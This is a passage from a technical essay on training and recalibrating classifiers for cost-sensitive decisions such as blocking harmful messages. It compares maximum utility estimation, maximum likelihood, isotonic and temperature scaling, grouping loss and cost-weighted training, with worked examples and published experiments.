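In the first design, estimating the decision rule directly by maximum utility does 13 points better than maximum likelihood (50% to 37%) when both use the misspecified linear model. It does 6 points worse (67% to 73%) when both use the correct cubic model.

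The formula for p(x) explains the gap between the linear models. With unlimited data, the linear maximum likelihood model acts on every item with x above 0. This rule gets every item between −1.58 and 1.58 wrong, because p(x) is above 0.5 from −1.58 to 0 and below 0.5 from 0 to 1.58. It achieves only about 34% of the attainable utility. The best single cut, at either x = −1.58 or x = 1.58, achieves about 67%. With only 75 observations, maximum utility estimation often misses the best cut, so it averages 50%.

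With equal stakes, adding cubic terms to the model in the second design raises maximum utility estimation from 71% to 81% but barely helps maximum likelihood, which stays at 60%. The extra terms improve maximum likelihood's overall fit to p(x), but they improve it little where p(x) crosses c. With unequal stakes, the gap widens to 72% for maximum utility estimation and 34% for maximum likelihood, because maximum likelihood does not take the stakes into account.

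Kernel regression, which estimates p(x) from nearby training examples without assuming a formula, performed worse than the cubic maximum utility rule in all four columns. A very flexible probability model would perform better with enough data, but 500 observations were too few.

Accuracy does not show most of these differences. In the first design with the rising threshold, the two linear rules classified 53% and 54% of new items correctly, yet one achieved 12% of the attainable utility and the other 32%. The true probabilities in this design are mostly close to 0.5, so even someone who knew them could not classify many more items correctly.

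These designs favor the method in one respect, because the cubic has exactly as many crossings as the decision requires. A developer with thousands of features has no simple way to count crossings.

### The price of ignoring probabilities

The objective changes only when a change in θ flips the decision on a message, so gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, has no slope to follow. Elliott and Lieli used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to θ and keeps those that improve the result. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a worse result, but less often as the search goes on. This works for a handful of parameters but is impractical for a guard model with billions.

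*Best subset binary prediction* (Chen and Lee, 2018) turned Manski's version into a mixed integer optimization problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Software for such problems can find the exact optimum or stop early with a known limit on how far its solution is from the optimum. The method also limits how many features the rule may use. For large models, developers instead replace the steps with a smooth weighted loss, which brings back some dependence on errors far from the threshold.

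A second problem is overfitting. In the first design, the cubic maximum utility rule achieved 226% of the attainable utility on its training data and 67% on new data. A result above 100% is possible because a flexible rule can fit chance variation in the 75 training labels, which even knowing p(x) would not predict. Maximum likelihood also overfitted, but less, with 139% on training data and 73% on new data.

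The third drawback is that the output is not a probability. Doubling h changes no decision, so training does not determine the scale of the scores. If the platform changes how it weighs the two kinds of error, it can't simply apply the new threshold c to the same scores, and reviewers can't read a score as a chance of harm.

### Later work on overfitting

In *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, Elliott and Lieli used a statistical test to choose between the linear and cubic models. In the first design with c = 0.5, maximum utility estimation achieved 61.5% with a test based on utility, compared with 57.3% with the standard test, which is based on the fit to p(x). The utility-based test rejected the linear model in almost 66% of samples, twice as often as the standard test, because it tests for misspecification that changes decisions.

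*Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (Su, 2019) proposes a more systematic approach. The developer fits a series of increasingly flexible models, such as linear, quadratic and cubic, each to maximize utility on the training data. The developer then subtracts an estimate of how much of each model's utility is due to overfitting, and picks the model with the highest remaining utility.

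One of Su's penalties is a worst-case bound that holds for any data, so it is usually too strict. Others are calculated from the training data. For the "maximal discrepancy" penalty, the developer splits the training set in half and searches for the rule whose average utility differs most between the halves. The halves differ only by chance, so a large difference means the model is flexible enough to fit noise. Su proved that, with these penalties, the expected utility approaches the maximum as the data grow, provided one of the models can get all the decisions right.

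Su tested the method on variants of Elliott and Lieli's designs, with 500 and 1,000 training observations. Maximum likelihood again did best when its model was correct and usually did worst when it was not. With a suitable data-based penalty, Su's method did better than both the statistical test and cross-validation. It also did better than common ways of choosing a probability model when the probability was misspecified.

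Su also pointed out that the costs don't matter if the model can classify all the training data correctly. A rule that makes no errors has a cost of zero whether c is 0.01 or 0.99, so it is optimal at every threshold. Large neural networks can often fit all their training labels, and for such a model, maximum utility estimation on the training set would not be threshold-specific.

Maximum utility estimation also provides no way to choose among the many rules that make no errors on the training examples. It treats a boundary that barely clears the examples as equal to one that leaves plenty of room, although the second is likely to do better on new data. *Support Vector Decision Making* (Sun, 2025) addresses this by adapting the support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on both sides. Sun's version uses the cost threshold as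 an extra feature. In simulations, it outperformed a version of Su's method, and it also outperformed maximum likelihood when the model was misspecified.

Sun mentions social media moderation as one possible use, but assumes that acting on an item doesn't affect the outcome the rule predicts. That assumption is reasonable for a single message, which is harmful or not before the filter processes it. Over time, though, blocked users may rephrase their messages, and a rule fitted narrowly to the old crossing points may then have its cutoffs in the wrong places.

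In *Learning An Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) apply the same idea to simple scoring systems that people can read and check. They train these systems to maximize net benefit, a measure from medicine, over a range of thresholds. At a single threshold, net benefit equals the maximum utility objective divided by 1 − c and by the number of cases, so both pick the same rule.

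### An application to bank loans

In *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, Lieli and White tried maximum utility estimation on data from 1,000 customers of a German bank in the early 1980s, 300 of whom had defaulted. The bank earns interest if a borrower repays and loses part of the loan otherwise, so it should approve a loan if the probability of repayment is above a threshold that depends on the loan's size, length and interest rate.

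Lieli and White compared three rules, all based on the terms of the loan, the borrower's credit history and the balance of the borrower's checking account. Two of the rules used probability estimates from the same logistic model, trained by maximum likelihood. One applied a constant threshold to these estimates, and the other applied the profit-maximizing threshold for each loan. The third was a linear rule trained directly to maximize profit. They trained the rules on 600 randomly chosen customers, tested them on the other 400, and repeated this 250 times. The table shows the average profit per applicant in German marks, relative to investing the money in government bonds.

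| Rule | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, constant threshold | 10.40 | −4.30 |
| Maximum likelihood, threshold set for each loan | 19.60 | 9.41 |
| Maximum utility, threshold set for each loan | 51.21 | 16.12 |

On new data, direct training produced about 70% more profit than the better logistic rule, even though borrowers repaid a slightly smaller share of the loans it approved (86% against 87%). But setting the right threshold for each loan, which required no retraining, added 13.71 marks, and direct training then added 6.71, so about two thirds of the total improvement came from the thresholds alone.

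Lieli and White present this as an illustration. The data contained no interest rates, so they assumed a rate 10 percentage points above that of government bonds. They also assumed how much the bank would recover after a default. The linear and logistic rules combine the features with the varying threshold differently, so some of the 6.71 marks may come from the change of formula rather than the training. The data include only people whose loans the bank had approved. Moderation teams have a similar problem if they label mainly the messages that an existing filter has flagged.

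### When does direct training win?

Operations researchers have studied the same choice for many kinds of decisions, such as how much stock to order. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of using a probability model. "Estimate-then-optimize" fits the model by maximum likelihood and then picks the decision that would be best if the model were true. "Integrated estimation-optimization" picks the parameters whose decisions would have led to the smallest loss on the training data. Maximum utility estimation is the integrated method for yes-or-no decisions.

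If the model is correct, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Near the best parameters, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the parameter error. Maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error in large samples, so estimating first has lower regret. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that estimating first is no more likely than the other method to exceed any given amount of regret.

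If the model is misspecified, the ranking of the two methods can reverse. With enough data, maximum likelihood converges to the parameters with the lowest log loss, while the integrated method converges to those with the lowest decision loss. By definition, the integrated method's parameters can't be worse for the decision, and if they are better, more data will not remove the difference.

The proof for correct models assumes that the best decision changes smoothly with the parameters. This is true when choosing the size of an order but not when deciding whether to block a message. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) study a class of problems that includes yes-or-no classification and also find that estimating first has an advantage when the model is correct.

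In the simplest example from Hu and colleagues, a decision-maker uses noisy observations of the costs to learn the point on a line at which acting becomes worthwhile. Regret fell roughly as 1/n with estimation first and roughly as n^(−2/3) with direct training. Ten times as much data therefore cut regret by a factor of about ten with estimation first, but by less than five with direct training. Direct training is slower because it uses less of the information in the data. For example, it can't distinguish two cutoffs that lie between the same pair of neighboring observations. Hu and colleagues also found that direct training helped with simple models that were bound to be misspecified.

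Taken literally, the 2023 theorem isn't much help to a developer. Almost every model is at least slightly wrong, so with enough data direct training should never do worse than estimating first. But a tiny misspecification can hardly matter in a small sample. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the two approaches in finite samples. Direct training has the advantage when the model is sufficiently wrong, while estimating first can still be better at avoiding very large regrets when the model is nearly right.

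*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of the misspecification with the random error in the estimates, which is on the order of 1/√n. Estimating first has lower regret when the misspecification is much smaller than the random error, and direct training has lower regret when it is much larger. When the two are similar, direct training has less bias but more variance, and either method can have lower regret. The direction of the misspecification also matters, because some kinds have almost no effect on the decision. These results again assume smooth decisions, so they can guide the choice for harm classifiers but are not guaranteed to hold.

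As a platform collects more labels, 1/√n shrinks, from 0.01 with 10,000 labels to 0.001 with a million, so a fixed misspecification matters more relative to random error. This tradeoff favors direct training for a rigid model with many labels, such as a linear probe, and log loss for a new type of harm with only a few hundred examples.

However, the theorems and simulations compare direct training with a probability model whose scores the decision-maker treats as correct probabilities. In Elliott and Lieli's first design, the linear maximum likelihood model does badly with c = 0.5 because it puts the cut at x = 0. But it already ranks items by x, and with unlimited data its score at the best cut, x = 1.58, is about 0.59. Raising the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.59 would achieve the same 67% as direct training, without changing the model.

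## When is it enough to recalibrate or move the threshold?

A fair test compares threshold-specific training with the best use of the scores a platform already has, whether by recalibrating them or moving the threshold. This usually costs far less than training a new model.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that no rule based only on the scores does better than applying the threshold c to calibrated scores. If the scores are not calibrated, the platform can first recalibrate them by replacing each score s with r(s), the share of harmful items among those with that score.

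The calibration curve plots r(s) against s. If the curve never falls as s rises, the platform can block the same items without recalibrating the scores by moving its decision threshold to the point where the curve reaches c. Moving the threshold takes no less work than recalibrating, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, because the platform needs labelled items to find that point. But recalibration also works when the curve goes up and down.

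A platform with a false positive budget has less reason to recalibrate. It sets its threshold using only the order of the scores, so a correction that preserves the order leaves it at the same operating point.

### Fitting the calibration curve

Platforms don't know r(s) and have to estimate it from labelled items that they kept out of training. Platt scaling assumes that the curve has a particular shape. It converts the score to log-odds, z = ln[s/(1 − s)], and replaces the score with

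1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))),

choosing a and b to minimize log loss on the labelled items. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets b to zero and divides the log-odds by a single number T. With T = 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the items by score, starts with their labels, and averages neighbors wherever a value is lower than the one before it. Suppose six sorted items have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Two zeros follow the 1 in second place, so the method averages these three labels and gives each item 1/3. The recalibrated scores are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

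Isotonic regression can't make decisions worse on the data used to fit it. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) proved in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* that, for every c, applying threshold c to the new scores gives no higher weighted error on those data than applying it to the old ones. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) showed in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that isotonic regression replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve. This fills in the dents but does not raise the points that the string touches, and a platform that gives each type of error a fixed weight would choose one of those points anyway.

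How much recalibration helps depends on the model. Gao and colleagues used isotonic regression with 2,000 labelled items to recalibrate five types of classifier on income and forest data. Average costs fell by about 20% for support vector machines, 12% for boosted trees, and 3% to 5% for naive Bayes and random forests. They barely changed for logistic regression, which was already nearly calibrated.

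*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison of recalibration methods, covering nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. It ranks methods by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. With older models for tabular data, the original scores won about half of their comparisons, and the best method won only about 60%. With image classifiers that made yes-or-no predictions, the original scores won less than 20%, while Platt scaling won more than 80%. Several methods made predictions worse on average, especially those that sort scores into bins. The comparison included no language models, so it is only indirect evidence about guard models.

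*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, acting as moderators. All six were overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of the decisions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after scaling.

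The decisions stayed the same because Hu cut the scores at 0.5, and temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. At other thresholds, it can make a large difference. If a platform with c = 0.1 rescales OLMo-2-7B's scores with T = 2.7, its threshold is equivalent to about 0.003 on the original scores. For Llama, with T = 9.0, the equivalent threshold is about three in a billion. Platt scaling can change decisions even at 0.5, because b shifts all the log-odds up or down.

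These temperatures would not carry over directly to a platform's traffic. About half of the items in Hu's test were harmful, and a model calibrated on such a sample will greatly overestimate the risk where one message in 1,000 is harmful. The platform would have to adjust the probabilities for the lower share of harmful messages or fit the calibration curve on its own traffic.

Better calibration also doesn't imply a better ranking. Hu asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer, but worse at identifying which answers were likely to be wrong. A platform that can recalibrate should prefer the signal with the better ranking, since it can correct the calibration later. Some models, such as gpt-5.4-mini in Hu's test, don't provide their probabilities, so the platform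 doesn't always have this choice.

The best correction may depend on whether a guard model is checking prompts or replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared temperature scaling with contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias towards one answer by giving it a blank input. Contextual calibration worked better for prompts, and temperature scaling worked better for replies.

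### When the scores are in the wrong order

All of these corrections except binning keep the order of the scores, or at most create ties. This is a problem if items with low scores are more harmful than items with higher ones.

Suppose a platform scores user-reported messages with a model whose only feature, x, measures how explicit the language is. Bland messages (x = 1) include many coded threats. Messages with mild swearing (x = 2) are mostly banter, and 30% of the most explicit messages (x = 3) are harmful. The model is logistic with one weight and a constant, so its score can either only rise or only fall as x increases.

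On the scale used for maximum utility estimation, blocking all messages of one kind gains the kind's share of messages times (p − c).

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| True probability of harm | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Score after training on log loss | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Gain from blocking, c = 0.20 | 0.025 | −0.045 | 0.060 |
| Gain from blocking, c = 0.35 | 0.010 | −0.090 | −0.030 |

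Training on log loss produces scores that rise with x, mainly because x = 3 is very common and much more harmful than x = 2. If a platform with c = 0.20 sets its threshold at 0.20, it blocks x = 2 and x = 3, for a total gain of 0.015. Raising the threshold to 0.24 blocks only x = 3 and increases the total gain to 0.060. No other rule that this model can represent does better, so training for the threshold would not increase the gain further.

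A platform with c = 0.35 should block only x = 1. But x = 1 has the lowest score, so any threshold that blocks it blocks everything, and the platform does best by blocking nothing. To gain the available 0.010, it needs a model whose score falls with x. Moving the threshold can't reverse the slope, but training for c = 0.35 would find that model.

Isotonic regression can't reverse the ranking either. Because x = 1 is more harmful than x = 2, it pools the two and gives both a score of 0.15, their average harm rate. Platt scaling leaves the scores unchanged, because it produces another logistic curve in x and the original model already minimizes log loss among such curves.

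Now suppose the platform replaces each of the three scores with the share of harmful messages it observes at that score. The new scores are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.30, which are the true probabilities. The correction works because each of the three kinds of message had a different old score, even though those scores were in the wrong order.

| Method, with unlimited data | Gain at c = 0.20 | Gain at c = 0.35 |
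|---|---|---|
| Original scores, cut at c | 0.015 | 0 |
| Platt scaling, cut at c | 0.015 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression, cut at c | 0.060 | 0 |
| Best moved threshold | 0.060 | 0 |
| Same model, trained for c | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| Separate correction for each score | 0.085 | 0.010 |

At c = 0.20, correcting each score separately even beats training for the threshold. The best decision is to block x = 1 and x = 3 but not x = 2. No rule that only rises or falls with x can do that, but the correction can because it adds a flexible second step to the rigid model.

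This is harder with real scores, which usually take thousands of different values. The platform has to group them into bins, and narrow bins contain few items. Berta, Bach and Jordan tried binning without constraining the order, using a logistic model that distinguished two types of forest. As the bins got finer, the fit to the calibration data kept improving, but predictions for new data got worse. Isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where predictions for new data were best.

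This example can't show how often the order is wrong in practice, which matters more. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes isotonic regression's assumption as a heuristic that a good predictor's calibration curve should be roughly monotone. A dip in the curve is most likely where the model has missed something systematic, such as a new code word among messages with low scores. Plotting the curve would reveal a large dip if the platform also labels some of the messages its filter lets through.

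### When different items share a score

Recalibrating scores cannot separate items that have the same score. Suppose two equally common kinds of message both score 0.3, but one kind is harmful 10% of the time and the other 50%. Overall, 30% of these messages are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a classifier gives the same score to two equally common kinds of message, one harmful 50% of the time and the other 10%. A platform that should block messages whose probability of harm exceeds c = 0.35 should block the first kind and allow the second. If it sees only the score, it has to treat them alike. Its regret is the average loss per message beyond that of the best decisions. Allowing both kinds gives a regret of 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.075, and blocking both gives 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.125. So the platform allows both, and neither recalibrating nor moving the threshold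 can bring its regret below 0.075.

The grouping loss is the variation in true probability among items with the same score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a formula that splits the expected loss of any set of scores into a calibration loss, the grouping loss, and a part that would remain even if the scores were the true probabilities. In this example, the expected Brier score is 0.21. The calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.04 (the true probability for each kind of item is 0.2 away from the average, and 0.2² = 0.04), and the remaining 0.17 is due to chance.

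Grouping loss can be large even when a model looks well calibrated. Gao and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial documents with known true probabilities and trained a misspecified logistic model to recognize a topic. The model's estimates were off by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.202 if every document were given the same probability. The calibration error was only 0.008 on their measure, so recalibration could have improved the estimates very little.

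Hand and Vinciotti's square is another example, because the log-loss model's lines of equal score passed through areas with different true probabilities.

Retraining can help only if the features contain the missing information. In the earlier example with the words "kill" and "process", a model that gives "process" a weight of zero assigns the same score to threats and to programmers' questions. A negative weight for "process" would separate them. If the features are identical for both kinds of message, a new loss can't separate them, and the platform needs better features.

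### Calibration regret and grouping regret

Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide a platform's total regret into two parts. Calibration regret is the extra loss from using the scores as they are instead of recalibrating them perfectly. Grouping regret is the extra loss from using perfectly recalibrated scores instead of the true probabilities.

Calibration regret arises only at scores where recalibration would change the decision, and each item at such a score adds |r(s) − c|. For the reported messages with c = 0.20, applying that threshold to the original scores wrongly allows messages with x = 1 and wrongly blocks those with x = 2. The regret is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.070. Because each kind of message has its own score, all of this is calibration regret.

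This definition assumes that the platform can fit a curve of any shape. Moving the threshold removes only 0.045 of the 0.070, and the other 0.025 remains because the scores are in the wrong order. A platform that uses only a threshold or isotonic regression may therefore not recover all of its calibration regret.

Grouping regret depends on how the true probabilities are distributed on either side of c, which a platform can't observe. But it must lie between two bounds that depend only on c, the average probability m among items with a given score, and the variance v of the true probabilities around m. If m is below c, the regret is at least

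v − m(c − m),

or zero if that is negative. If m is above c, the subtracted term is (1 − m)(m − c). In both cases the regret is at most

½ · (√(v + (m − c)²) − |m − c|).

The lower bound subtracts the largest variance that could exist without causing regret. With m = 0.30 and c = 0.35, the true probabilities could all be either 0 or 0.35, in which case allowing everything would add no regret. Their variance would be 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. The two kinds that share a score have a variance of 0.04, so at least 0.04 − 0.015 = 0.025 of regret is unavoidable. The actual regret is 0.075, close to the upper bound of 0.078.

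The same two kinds produce very different amounts of regret at other thresholds:

| Cost threshold c | Best decision from the score | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Block both | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | Block both | 0 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| 0.30 | Either | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.35 | Allow both | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.60 | Allow both | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

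At c = 0.05 and c = 0.60, both kinds of item should get the same decision, so their shared score does no harm. Grouping loss matters most where the recalibrated score is close to c, so a platform only needs a model that separates the items near its threshold well.

### Predicting the gain from retraining

To use the bounds, a platform has to estimate v. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divided the scores into 15 bins with equal numbers of items. In each bin, a small decision tree split the items into at most five groups based on the features in the model's last layer. If the groups have different shares of harmful items, the bin mixes items with different true probabilities.

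This method finds only part of the variation. If a tree separates the two kinds imperfectly, into equal groups that are 20% and 40% harmful, the estimated variance is 0.01 instead of 0.04. This problem is hard to avoid because, as Gao and colleagues proved, no test on a labelled sample can reliably distinguish correct probabilities from badly wrong ones if items almost never repeat. For example, a sample of 1,000 different messages that are each harmful with probability 0.3 looks much like one in which 300 are certain to be harmful and 700 are certain not to be.

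Perez-Lebel and colleagues then checked whether their estimates predict how much a correction helps. They took six pre-trained hate speech detectors and 14 datasets, and set the costs so that c took 11 values between 0.01 and 0.99. They tried nine corrections. Five were recalibration methods, including isotonic regression and Platt scaling. The others could also use the model's internal features:

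- Fine-tuning refitted the last layer.
- Two versions of stacking trained a second model, either a random forest or boosted trees, on the features and the original score.
- The ninth method recalibrated scores separately within the groups found by the decision trees, a form of multicalibration.

| What they predicted | Estimate they used | Share of variation explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from isotonic regression | Calibration regret | 0.88 |
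| Further gain from the four other methods | Grouping regret | about 0.5 |
| Total gain from fine-tuning | Both regrets added together | 0.83 |
| Total gain from fine-tuning | Calibration regret alone | 0.6 |

The 0.88 is not very surprising, because both numbers come from comparing scores with observed frequencies. The 0.5 comes from a harder test, and it was far better than the results for the Brier score, the area under the ROC curve and the usual calibration errors, none of which explained more than 10% of the further gain. Calibration errors also predicted the gain from recalibration itself poorly. They average over all scores, but a model badly calibrated around 0.9 can still make the right decisions at c = 0.1.

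Among the recalibration methods, isotonic regression produced the largest gains and was at least ten times faster than the others. This seems to conflict with *CalArena*, where Platt scaling did better. One likely reason is that Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probabilities instead of the log-odds, a variant that also did badly in *CalArena*. They also measured success by the cost of decisions, while *CalArena* used the Brier score.

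Fine-tuning and stacking gained more than any recalibration method, so these detectors did have substantial grouping regret. Stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression, but isotonic regression is so fast that the ratio is little guide to whether a platform could run stacking. On average, the gain beyond recalibration was largest for c around 0.5 and smaller for c below 0.05 or above 0.95. A platform has c below 0.05 if it considers a missed harm more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful block.

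The gains may be larger than a typical platform would see. One of the six detectors was designed for Portuguese and another for Tamil mixed with English, but the datasets are mainly in English. *Beyond calibration* found that grouping loss in vision and language models is most noticeable when new data differ from the training data. Some of the datasets also combine several of the others, so the results are not fully independent.

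Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend estimating both calibration regret and grouping regret before changing a model. If most of the regret comes from calibration, recalibration is enough. If grouping regret dominates, the platform should compare it with the cost of retraining and the risks of deploying a new model. If both are close to zero and the decisions are still not good enough, the platform needs more informative features. Because the estimate of grouping loss misses some of the variation, a low value is weaker evidence than a high one.

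Their experiment doesn't show whether retraining should target a particular threshold. For fine-tuning, they fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the last layer's features, using scikit-learn's default settings, and used its probabilities at every value of c. The gains therefore show the benefit of adapting a model to new data. A test of threshold-specific training would refit the last layer separately for each c, for example by weighting errors by their cost, and compare the results with a recalibrated ordinary refit.

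## What does weighting errors by their cost change in training?

Cost weighting, the simplest kind of threshold-specific training, changes only how much each training example counts. It multiplies the loss on every harmless item by c and the loss on every harmful item by 1 − c, and the platform then applies a threshold of 0.5 to the resulting scores. With c = 0.1, a harmful item counts nine times as much as a harmless one. Unlike the direct utility objective, the weighted log loss is still smooth, so gradient descent works on it as usual.

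Take a large group of messages that share the same features and are harmful with probability p. If the model can score this group freely, the weighted log loss is lowest at

q_w = (1 − c)p / [(1 − c)p + c(1 − p)].

When p = c, the two terms in the denominator are equal, so the score is 0.5. With c = 0.1, a message with a 10% chance of being harmful scores 0.50 and one with a 20% chance scores 0.69. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to these scores therefore gives the same decisions as applying a threshold of 0.1 to the true probabilities.

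Weighting adds the same amount, ln[(1 − c)/c], to the log-odds of every score, which is 2.2 for c = 0.1. A logistic model with a constant term can match that shift by changing only the constant. So if the model is correct and the data are plentiful, the weighted and unweighted versions rank all messages identically, and weighting has the same effect as moving the threshold.

### Elkan's case for leaving the data alone

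Elkan proved a version of this for people who change the training data instead of the loss. To make a cut at 0.5 equivalent to a cut at c, they should multiply the number of harmless examples by c/(1 − c). With c = 0.1, they would keep one in nine harmless messages, chosen at random. Elkan also argued that this adjustment is of little use for two popular types of classifier.

The first was naive Bayes, which spam filters have long used. It estimates how often each word appears in harmful and in harmless messages, then combines these frequencies with the overall share of harmful messages. Throwing away eight of every nine harmless messages leaves the word frequencies among harmless messages roughly unchanged. Only the overall share changes, which shifts every message's log-odds by the same amount. Naive Bayes tends to give scores that are too extreme but in about the right order, so Elkan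 recommended finding the best threshold by experiment.

The second was the decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature makes the resulting groups most uniform. Elkan proved that when uniformity is measured using √(p(1 − p)), the share of harmful examples doesn't affect the choice of feature. For other common measures, the effect is usually small. Pruning, which removes branches from a finished tree, is much more sensitive to that share. When harm is rare, a standard pruning method can reduce the tree to a single leaf that labels everything harmless. Elkan's remedy was to skip pruning rather than reweight the data.

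### Rotation and regularization

Five years later, Microsoft researchers Yih, Goodman and Hulten disagreed, pointing out two effects that Elkan's argument leaves out (*Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, 2006).

Weighting errors can rotate the boundary of a logistic model, which moving the threshold can't do. Weighting changes which examples dominate the fit, and if no single set of feature weights suits all of them, the feature weights change too. In a spam filter, for example, the word "unsubscribe" helps separate personal mail from bulk mail but does little to separate spam from legitimate newsletters. If good mail counts for more in training, the newsletters that contain "unsubscribe" lower that word's feature weight relative to words that only spammers use. This changes how the model ranks messages, so the ROC curve changes as well.

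The direction of this effect follows from the view of training losses as averages over thresholds. For a logistic model with a constant term, cost weighting is equivalent to replacing log loss's weight on each threshold t, 1/[t(1 − t)], with

1/[t(1 − t)(c + (1 − 2c)t)],

up to a constant factor. The table shows these weights relative to the weight at t = 0.5.

| Threshold t | Log loss | Cost weighting, c = 0.35 | Cost weighting, c = 0.1 |
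|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 36 | 117 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Cost weighting is therefore a crude form of tailoring. It shifts emphasis towards the end of the scale nearer c but doesn't concentrate it around c. With c = 0.1, the weight keeps rising as t falls below 0.1, and with c = 0.35, the fit barely differs from the one ordinary log loss gives.

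The other effect is that larger weights weaken regularization, which limits how far a small sample can push a model's parameters toward extreme values. Naive Bayes usually regularizes by adding one to every word count. Yih and colleagues give the example of ten good messages in which word A never appears and word B appears once. After adding one, the estimated frequencies are 1/11 and 2/11, so B looks twice as typical of good mail as A. If each good message counts ten times, the frequencies become 1/101 and 11/101, and the single message containing B makes it look eleven times as typical. In regularized logistic regression, larger weights on the data similarly make the penalty on large parameters relatively weaker.

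This second effect is unrelated to the threshold itself. A developer could also produce it by directly weakening the regularization for good mail, so a gain from cost weighting doesn't prove that the original model was trained for the wrong threshold.

### The Hotmail experiment

Yih and colleagues tested weighting on Hotmail messages. Each day, Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers to label a message they had received as good or spam. The training set had 765,000 messages from July to November 2005, and the test set had 150,000 from the first half of December. The features were words from the subject line and body. Losing good mail is worse than receiving spam, so they counted each good message ten times. If the tenfold weight reflected the costs exactly, c would be 10/11, or 0.91.

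They also invented a two-stage method. Its idea is that a filter with a low false positive rate gains nothing from studying obviously good mail, which it will let through anyway, or spam so well disguised that it will never catch it. Training works as follows:

1. Split the training messages into ten parts, and score each part with a classifier trained on the other nine.
2. Discard every message that scores below a first cut, whether it is good or spam. (Yih and colleagues set this cut at a false positive rate of about 20%.)
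3. Train a second classifier, with the same features, on the messages that remain.

The split into ten is necessary because the classifiers were almost perfect on their own training data. A model scoring messages it was trained on would have left hardly any good mail above the first cut. In use, a new message first goes to a classifier trained on all the data. If the message scores below the first cut, it keeps that score; otherwise it gets the second classifier's score. Both scores estimate the same probability, because whether a message scores above the first cut depends only on its features.

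The table shows how much less spam the new filters missed than the original ones at the same false positive rate.

| Training method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Good mail weighted tenfold | about 18% | about 10% |
| Two-stage | about 18% | about 25% |
| Both together | a little over 20% | up to 40% |

With an 18% reduction, a filter that missed 20% of spam would miss 16.4%. These gains are improvements in ranking because the comparison is at equal false positive rates. For naive Bayes, they contradict Elkan's expectation. At false positive rates below 6%, though, combining the methods did about as well as the two-stage method alone for logistic regression, and worse for naive Bayes.

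The second classifier used the same information as the first but could weight the words differently. Words such as "unsubscribe" and "click" were stronger signs of spam in the first stage than in the second, where most of the remaining good mail was also commercial. Two linear models joined at a cutoff can represent patterns that a single linear model cannot, so part of the two-stage gain comes from the richer model.

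These results are hard to carry over to current safety classifiers. The volunteers mislabelled roughly 3% of messages, and most of the apparent false positives at rates of 3% or below turned out to be labelling errors. The published curves cover false-positive rates from about 2% to 14%, while a guard model may be limited to 0.1%, a rate at which an experiment with these labels can't measure performance. The weighting also makes some labelling errors more harmful, because a spam message that a volunteer marked as good gets ten times its normal influence.

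### Weighting items by their distance from the threshold

Cost weights depend only on an item's label. A harmless message that scores 0.001 gets the same weight as one that scores just under the threshold, although only the second is likely to affect a decision. Hand and Vinciotti's local fitting instead weights items according to their scores. Those scores have to come from a model, so the manual for *dalr*, a software implementation, describes an iterative procedure that begins with an ordinary logistic regression and uses its estimates to set the weights.

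A modern version appears in Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021), in *Tailored Bayes*. They fit a first model, and then fit a second one in which an item with a first estimate of q counts

exp[−λ(q − c)²].

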